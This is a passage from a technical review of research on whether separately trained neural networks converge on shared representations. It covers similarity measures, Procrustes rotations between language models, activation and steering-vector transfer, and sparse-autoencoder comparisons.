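| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score, but not in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues instead compared the middle or last layers of each model, calibration did not reverse the CKA trend in any family.

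This doesn't establish that networks converge in their overall arrangement. Only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA were available, too few for a statistically significant trend. The result also depends on how the activations are prepared, because Huh and colleagues had limited the largest values before comparing models. Without this step, the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So the trend that Gröger and colleagues found to be robust is fragile in at least one model family.

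Shi and colleagues explain the wider dispute by arranging the possible tests in a lattice, ordered by strength. If two networks have the same distances, they also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse. Under the Platonic hypothesis, networks agree near the top of this ordering, but the main evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

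The training method can also determine which tests two networks pass. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks without a ReLU to compress and rebuild data. Under plain gradient descent, no pair matched closely in distances or neighbours, however much data the networks received. With weight decay or small starting weights, pairs matched reliably once they had enough data. This fits Saxe and colleagues' finding that networks with the same outputs can have different similarities between items unless their weights are small.

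All these studies support the claim that vision and language models share more neighbours than expected by chance. Gröger and colleagues showed that uncalibrated CKA can't be compared fairly between models of different sizes, and Shi and colleagues showed that calibrating the best layers can introduce a new distortion. We don't yet know whether larger models become more similar in their overall arrangement.

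### How detailed the shared structure is

Two models may share neighbours among 1,024 items without agreeing closely, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% and can be quite unlike it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap for ten neighbours in one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. They give the example of a car, where with more photographs to choose from, the nearest one in a vision model may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in a language model describes a car of the same make, whatever the angle.

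The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of items, so Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to a change of scale. The ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. But the change of scale had far less effect on more closely related models. Pairs of vision models or language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 with millions of items. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, the overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds hardly changed as they added image captions. Separately trained networks can therefore match in fine detail, but vision and language models mostly don't.

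Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, which could explain the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested this by using a language model to write longer captions. Agreement between vision and language models rose at first but stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and it remained well below the agreement between two vision models. Most of what the two kinds of model shared lay in a few strong directions. The correlation between distances was 0.75 when only the top three directions in each model were used, but fell to 0.55 when all the others were added.

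Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests no longer went with greater overlap on the Wikipedia captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) recovered the trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and overlap with a vision model was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality matters as well as length. Skill at mathematics had no significant correlation with overlap.

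With these captions, the overlap exceeded 0.3, which was higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. Herbst and colleagues also found that, in language models with 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, about 100 directions captured most of the overlap.

### An explanation from shared attributes

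A list of discrete features could explain why networks share neighbours but not distances. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) assume that each item has a small set of attributes, the same in every network. A network represents the item as

m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + … + noise

where each a is the direction for one of the item's attributes and each m is its strength. The directions and strengths differ between networks. If the directions within a network are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two items is roughly the sum, over the attributes they share, of the product of the two strengths. Two items with many attributes in common are therefore close in every network with little noise, but how close depends on the strengths in each network.

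Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on various models and compared the similarities between items using the SAEs' latents instead of the models' original activations. Vision and language models often agreed more when compared this way. The researchers also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if networks learn rare words with more noise.

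These results are consistent with a shared list of attributes but don't show that one exists. Bangachev and colleagues assumed that it does. Their comparison measures whether items with similar latents in one model also have similar latents in the other, which can be true even if no latent in one matches a latent in the other. Even SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn many different latents. The higher agreement may also come from removing noise or weak directions, since Herbst and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest directions slightly improved the overlap for some models.

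### Which dimensions recur in 162 vision models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* examines what the shared structure consists of. The researchers gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they made a table S of the similarities between all pairs of photographs, using the layer before the output. They then looked for a table W with 50 columns and no negative numbers such that

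S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for food. The similarity of two photographs is approximately the sum of the products of their values on each of the 50 dimensions.

This gave 8,100 dimensions in total. The researchers matched dimensions one to one between each pair of models. They then scored each dimension by how well it matched its partners on average, after correcting for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition on the same model gave a typical score of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were less consistent across models than across repeated runs on one model.

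People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no clear theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. About 80% of the most widely shared dimensions grouped photographs by meaning or kind of object, sometimes together with appearance. Among the dimensions specific to a few models, those that people could interpret more often reflected colour or texture.

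Convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same images did not differ significantly in how many recurring dimensions they had. Training on a larger set of images made no difference, and neither the number of weights nor accuracy on ImageNet correlated with recurrence. In one comparison of networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more recurring dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise, though all the networks in this comparison had fewer than most other models.

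The lack of a link with accuracy seems to conflict with Huh and colleagues' first result, but their 78 models included dozens of small networks trained on synthetic or unusual images. Perhaps weak models lack the shared structure, but further improvements to a reasonably good model don't add to it.

Models with more recurring dimensions also better predicted neural activity in a macaque's visual cortex and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. The researchers suggest that these dimensions reflect the visual world rather than any particular model's design. But they used photographs of everyday objects, and most of the models were built to recognise such objects, so the choice of images and models may have favoured human categories.

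### Similarity without a shared list of features

Two networks can have high overall similarity while sharing few of their features. Suppose they share three features, each with a variance of 10, and each network also has 100 features of its own, each with a variance of 1. If all the features are independent and have perpendicular directions, CKA squares the variances, so with many inputs the score is about 300/(300 + 100) = 0.75, even though 100 of each network's 103 features are missing from the other.

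The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault makes the same point about networks and brains in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026). He argues that measures weighting directions by their variance are barely affected by the many weak ones, so a small shared core can coexist with many dimensions specific to one system. But weak directions are not the only ones that differ, because in the 162 vision models, dimensions that seldom recurred contributed as much to a model's similarities as those that recurred often.

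Two networks can also have high similarity without having a definite list of features. For example, both might represent colour as points spread evenly around a circle, which has no correct set of axes. If the two circles match after a rotation, CKA is 1.

Conversely, two networks with exactly the same features can have low similarity. Suppose both have independent features for "red" and "round" along perpendicular directions. In one network, the features' variances are 9 and 1, and in the other they are 1 and 9. CKA is then (9 + 9)/(81 + 1) ≈ 0.22, although every feature has an exact counterpart. Differences in variance affect nearest neighbours less, but they can still change them.

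A high similarity score also doesn't show what the features represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a problem that Fodor described in 1987. If a horse in poor light produces the same activation as a dog, correlation alone can't establish whether that activation represents dogs or "dogs and badly lit horses". Two networks could make the same mistake and have perfectly matching similarities, so Landau and Keren conclude that agreement between networks doesn't show that the networks are converging on reality. They argue that what an activation represents depends partly on how the rest of the network uses it, which similarity scores don't measure.

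## Moving features and activations from one language model to another

A more direct test than comparing similarities is to move an activation or a direction from one network into another and check whether the second network can use it. The axes of the two networks don't correspond, so researchers first have to fit a map between the activation spaces. The simplest map that works is a Procrustes rotation.

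### Fitting the rotation

Let aᵢ be model A's activation for input i, and bᵢ model B's activation for the same input, each with its model's average subtracted. We want the rotation or reflection R that makes the following error as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖aᵢ‖² + Σᵢ ‖bᵢ‖² − 2 Σᵢ bᵢ · Raᵢ

The first two terms on the right don't depend on R, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The best R is therefore the one that makes Σᵢ bᵢ · Raᵢ as large as possible. To find it, we add up the tables bᵢaᵢᵀ for all inputs and use singular value decomposition to write the total as USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and S has strengths s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal. The sum then equals s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + …, where the q's are the diagonal entries of UᵀRV. No entry of a rotation can exceed 1, so the maximum occurs when every q is 1, which gives

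R = UVᵀ

In two dimensions, we only have to find an angle. Suppose that two models represent three countries as follows:

| Country | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 1) | (−2, 4.4) |
| Germany | (1, −1) | (2.4, 1.6) |
| Japan | (−3, 0) | (−0.4, −6) |

The tangent of the best angle is Σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) divided by Σ(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂), where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two coordinates. Here the tangent is 32.8/2.4, so the angle is 85.8 degrees. Model B's activations are about 2.06 times as large as model A's. If model A represents Italy as (1, 2), rotating and scaling this point gives a prediction of about (−4.0, 2.4) for model B. The fit didn't include Italy, so comparing this prediction with model B's real activation is a fair test.

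The fit to the three original countries is a much weaker test. The correct pairing scores 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the best rotation still scores 0.79 if we wrongly pair A's France with B's Germany, A's Germany with B's Japan and A's Japan with B's France. A rotation can still fit wrong pairs well in larger spaces, because in 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, half as many as an unrestricted linear map.

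### What training determines

One reason to expect a simple map comes from identifiability theory, which asks how far a model's outputs determine its internal representations. Consider a model that gives output y the probability

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

where f(x) is the last-layer activation for input x and g(y) is the list of output weights for y. Language models and most classifiers have this form. We can double the first coordinate of every f and halve the first coordinate of every g without changing any probability, although the distances between activations change. The same is true of any invertible linear map A, as long as A⁻ᵀ (the transpose of its inverse) acts on the output weights.

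*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) contains a proof of the converse. If two models give exactly the same probabilities, their last-layer activations differ only by a linear map. The argument is short. For any output y and a fixed reference output y₀,

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same in both models. If f(x) has M dimensions, we need M outputs whose weight differences are linearly independent. These give M linear equations, and solving them expresses one model's f(x) as a linear map of the other's. A language model easily meets this condition because it has tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions.

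But separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, and almost the same isn't enough, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved. A small version of their construction has four classes in a plane:

| Class | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
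| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Plane | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

If each class's output weights are ten times its activation, both models give the right class a probability of 99.99%, so their outputs are nearly identical. Yet no linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. In model 1, the activations for cat and ship add up to zero, so they would still add up to zero after any linear map, but in model 2 they add up to (1, 1). Longer output weights would bring the two models' probabilities even closer together and leave the activations just as different.

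In practice, too, Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. They also devised a stricter measure of how close two models' output probabilities are, which compares how log-probabilities vary, including those of unlikely outputs. Models that are close by this measure do have similar representations.

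The theorem also covers only the layer that feeds the output, while most transfer experiments use earlier layers. It allows any linear map, so it can't explain why a rotation would be enough. The rotation theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* doesn't explain this for language models either, because it requires two observations of the same scene, and next-token prediction uses two parts of one document.

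Normalization may be part of the answer. Many transformer layers divide each activation by its length before using it. If we stretched one axis of the activation space, different activations would change length by different factors, and no fixed set of weights could undo that. A rotation leaves all lengths unchanged. Murphy and Brostow (2026) use this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* to show that a model's behaviour fixes the angles in its residual stream. They stress that this result applies to one model at a time. It makes comparing angles between two models meaningful but gives no reason to expect the angles to agree.

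### Plato's Key

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether one language model can use another's activation in place of its own. They gave a recipient model the prompt "The capital of Germany is". They then took a donor model's activation at the word "France", mapped it into the recipient's activation space and replaced the recipient's activation at "Germany" with it. The transfer had worked if the recipient answered "Paris".

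The map was a rotation with a single scale factor:

z′ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

Here z is the donor's activation, μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average activations, and s is the ratio of their overall spreads. The rotation was fitted with the formula above, using fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. Neither model received further training.

The experiment covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, each model with between 1.5 and 27 billion weights. The researchers used 8,800 facts about 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and for each pair kept only those that both models recalled. No subject appeared in both the training and the test facts. They used a third set of facts to choose the layers for the swap.

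The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of swaps, with a range of 34% to 46%. When the researchers used the recipient's own activation for "France", the median was still only 55%, perhaps because other positions and layers still hold information about Germany. This makes 55% a fairer standard than 100%. With the best control for each pair, such as a random rotation or one fitted to shuffled facts, the recipient gave the donor's answer at most 2.2% of the time.

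| Donor → recipient | Rotated donor activation | Recipient's own activation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → Llama-3.2-3B | 43% | 46% |
| GLM-4-9B → Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → Mistral-7B | 34% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B → Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38% | 63% |

On average across the pairs, the rotated activation was about 74% as successful as the recipient's own. The average was the same whether the paired models came from the same family or different ones, so the result doesn't depend on models sharing a developer.

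More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. Ridge regression, which fits any linear map but penalizes large entries, was significantly worse in 11 of the 20 pairs and better in one. Much of this disadvantage seems to come from shrinkage. When the fit is imperfect, moving every prediction towards the average can lower the squared error, but a prediction close to the average doesn't identify a particular country. After the researchers rescaled its predictions, ridge regression was worse in only three pairs and better in four. A small trained network did no better than ridge regression without rescaling. The flexible maps had few facts to learn from, so their failure to do better doesn't prove that the true relation is exactly a rotation.

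Cheng and colleagues also chained rotations, mapping an activation from model A to B and then from B to C. This kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of rotating directly from A to C. When they rotated only the 256 strongest directions of variation in each model, which takes 32,640 adjustable numbers, they kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. The researchers take both results as signs that the models share a structure with far fewer dimensions than the models have.

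Finally, they tested "dark memories", facts that the recipient seemed to store but failed to recall. A rotated donor activation recovered 18% of them, while the controls recovered 1.1% or less, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the fact was already in the recipient's weights and the donor's activation provided a better key for looking it up. This explanation assumes that the donor's activation identifies the subject without already containing the answer. If a donor's activation at "France" included something about Paris, the recipient could read the answer from it instead of retrieving the fact from its own weights.

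### Whether this validates the Platonic hypothesis

Two days after the result appeared, Trask (2026) concluded in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that networks "are converging on the same neurons" and that laboratories are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of one AI. The experiment doesn't support the first claim, because a rotation generally turns each axis of one model into a mixture of many axes of the other. If the models had the same neurons, reordering them would have been enough to align the models. When Dravid and colleagues compared neurons directly, only a small percentage matched in the largest models.

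The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis itself is better but still limited. The researchers specified which activations to match and used only facts that both models already knew, so the result reveals little about what the models don't have in common. They also tested only factual recall. All 12 models learned from text, much of which probably overlaps, so the result can't show whether the match extends to models trained on other kinds of data.

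The swap also tolerates a lot of error. It works if the recipient's later layers treat the transferred activation as France rather than some other country, even if it isn't an exact copy of the recipient's own activation for "France". In the example with three countries, the predicted point for Italy could be far from Italy's actual point and still be closer to it than to any other country's. A successful transfer can therefore lose many finer distinctions.

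Some evidence also suggests that a model's design affects its representations, which one wouldn't expect if the world alone determined them. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared models that read text in one direction with models that read it in both. Reading direction predicted the similarity of middle layers, as measured by CKA, better than the company that made the model or the training data did. The results for nearest-neighbour overlap were unclear, and the study included few models.

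### Moving directions instead of activations

An activation for "France" combines many features. To move a single feature, researchers can transfer a steering vector, a direction they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025), Huang, Huang and colleagues found that a linear map could align different language models' steering vectors for the same concept. The map also worked for concepts it had not been fitted on, and vectors from small models could steer larger models.

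A general linear map transforms directions that change an activation differently from directions that read it. If activations transform by A, a steering vector, which is added to an activation to change it, also transforms by A. A probe, which reads an activation to measure how strongly a feature is present, transforms by A⁻ᵀ, as the output weights did above. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that the two rules are the same for a rotation. It also stresses that successful transfer shows what a direction does in the second model, but not that the two representations are identical.

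Murphy and Brostow carried out the broadest test of rotated steering vectors. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, there or later in the text. Let J be a table of how much each number in the final layer changes, on average, when each number in the chosen layer changes slightly, and let u be the word's output weights. The direction is then

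v = Jᵀu

They fitted a rotation to these vectors for 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, in 56 pairings of 17 language models from different families. A vector for "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so they compared these side effects across 2,499 other words. In late layers, the side effects of a rotated vector had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vector. A shuffled rotation gave a correlation of zero, and the best linear map gave 0.78. Rescaling the axes to match each model's own variation, in addition to rotating, closed most of the gap between the rotation and the best linear map.

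Part of this agreement comes from the output weights, which already place related words close together. The CKA similarity between models was 0.64 for the output weights alone and 0.78 for the vectors from late layers. The intermediate layers therefore account for only part of the 0.78.

The rotations also worked between text and images. The researchers took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added the result to one half of a picture with a dog on each side, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in that half only. Across many such tests, it named the new object in the correct half 92% of the time. Rotated vectors also changed what the image generator SDXL drew in 55% of images, compared with 89% for SDXL's own vectors.

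Both of those models had learned from images paired with text, which could have created the match. The researchers therefore tested 19 image classifiers trained without text. Rotated word vectors raised the score of the right class in all 437 pairings of a classifier and a language model, but by only 23% as much as the classifier's own vectors did. About two-thirds of the increase also went to related classes, so much of what transferred was a broad category rather than a particular object.

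The method failed for vision models trained without labels. Their vectors were less similar to those of language models than vectors from networks with randomized layers were. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the match requires a model trained to produce meaningful outputs, such as words or object classes. As in the colour experiments, shared labels may therefore account for part of the similarity.

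### Translation without matched pairs

All these maps require paired inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces for whole passages so that a search engine can find similar passages. The method used two unmatched collections of embeddings, one from each model, to learn to translate one model's embeddings into the other's, without access to either model. The translations had high cosine similarity to the correct embeddings, even for models with different designs and training data.

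The example with three countries shows how this can work. In both models, France and Germany are the closest pair and France and Japan are the furthest apart. Only one way of matching the points between models preserves the order of the three distances, so we could find it without labels. This wouldn't work for the equilateral triangle of a fully collapsed classifier, where every matching fits equally well. Successfully matching embeddings without labels therefore shows that they share a detailed, uneven shape, which is stronger evidence of recurrence than a map fitted to known pairs.

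Jha and colleagues also showed that someone who steals only the embeddings from a database could translate them and learn enough to classify the original documents or infer some of their attributes. But embeddings are a special case, because embedding models are explicitly trained to place similar texts close together. The translator is also a trained network that maps embeddings through a common intermediate space, so its success doesn't show that a single rotation would be enough. And translating whole embeddings doesn't show whether the two models divide them into the same features.

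### Comparing dictionaries

Researchers use SAEs to compare individual features. Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on two small language models that differed only in their seeds. They ran the same text through both models and paired latents whose activations rose and fell together. This needs no rotation, because it compares when latents activate rather than their directions. The latents matched across the two models better than the neurons did.

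Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, paired latents in the same way between models of different sizes. Using measures that ignore rotation, they found that the decoder directions of the paired latents were arranged more similarly in the two models than those of randomly paired latents. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Most of Mamba's latents had a similar counterpart in a transformer.

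However, separately trained SAEs disagree even on the same model, so a missing match might be the fault of the dictionaries. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by training a single dictionary for several vision models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share one list of latents. During training, one model's encoder produces the strengths z for an image, and every model's decoder has to rebuild its own activation from the same z. The loss is

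Σⱼ ‖hⱼ − Dⱼz‖²

where hⱼ is model j's activation and Dⱼ is its decoder.

This design removes the need for matching, but it also creates some of the apparent agreement between models. Every latent has a column in every decoder, whether or not that decoder's model has the feature. Suppose one model has a feature for striped animals, and another has separate features for zebras, along (1, 0), and tigers, along (0, 1). If half of the striped animals are zebras and half are tigers, the best column for the "striped" latent in the second model's decoder is (0.5, 0.5). This column removes half of the squared error for each animal, so the latent looks shared even though the second model has no feature for stripes.

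Training also pushes the encoders to agree. A latent lowers the error of every model that represents its feature, so when the number of active latents is limited, shared features have an advantage over those found in only one model. A better test is to run each encoder separately on new images and compare which latents they activate. If two encoders activate 32 latents each and have 24 in common, they share 24 of 40 distinct latents, an overlap of 0.6. That would be far above chance, but because training rewards agreement, the eight latents that differ in each model would be as informative as the 24 that match. Training the same dictionary on one real model and one with random weights would show how much overlap the method produces by itself.

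### Latents that match but do not work

McCann warned in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026) that a high matching score doesn't guarantee that one model's dictionary will work on another. McCann trained SAEs on nine copies of Pythia-70M with different seeds. In the middle layers, at least 99% of latents had a partner in another copy's SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. In a small transformer trained to match brackets, 98% of latents had such a partner.

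McCann then ran one copy's SAE on another copy's activations. In most layers of Pythia, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation every time. The tomato example shows how this can happen. An SAE trained on network A has one latent for each axis. Network B represents a pea as (−0.71, 0.71), so the first latent would be 0, the second would be 0.71, and the SAE would rebuild the pea as (0, 0.71).

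McCann fitted a Procrustes rotation to one batch of activations and used it to rotate the second copy's activations. The first copy's SAE then explained 85–99% of their variation. The rotations looked completely random in McCann's statistical tests, as expected if the random starting weights determine how each copy's axes are turned.

However, good reconstruction is weak evidence of shared features. In the bracket-matching network, an SAE also explained 94–98% of the variation in random noise with the same average and correlations between neurons as the real activations. A rotation could therefore restore the score by lining up only the strongest directions of variation. A stricter test is whether each latent fires on the same inputs in both copies. In Pythia, the average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Only 15–51%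 of latents had a correlation above 0.5, so the rotation helps but doesn't make individual latents interchangeable between the two copies.

The high decoder cosines are harder to explain. If the rotation between two copies is random, a feature's direction in one should be almost perpendicular to its direction in the other. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to any given one typically has a cosine of about 0.16. So the decoders can't match at a cosine of 0.9 if each follows its own copy's features.

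The SAEs may have started from the same random dictionary, and their decoders may have stayed close to it while the encoders adapted to each copy. Shared starting points similarly produced the apparent consistency of archetypal SAEs. The 98% would then be a property of the SAEs rather than the models. This wouldn't affect the matches that Bricken and Lan found, since both paired latents by when they fire.

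In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the same work, McCann asks readers to scrutinize the claim that the rotations are random. McCann says that finding a pair of large models for which rotating the activations doesn't improve reconstruction would refute the broader account. Repeating the experiment with a different starting dictionary for each SAE would also test the cosines.
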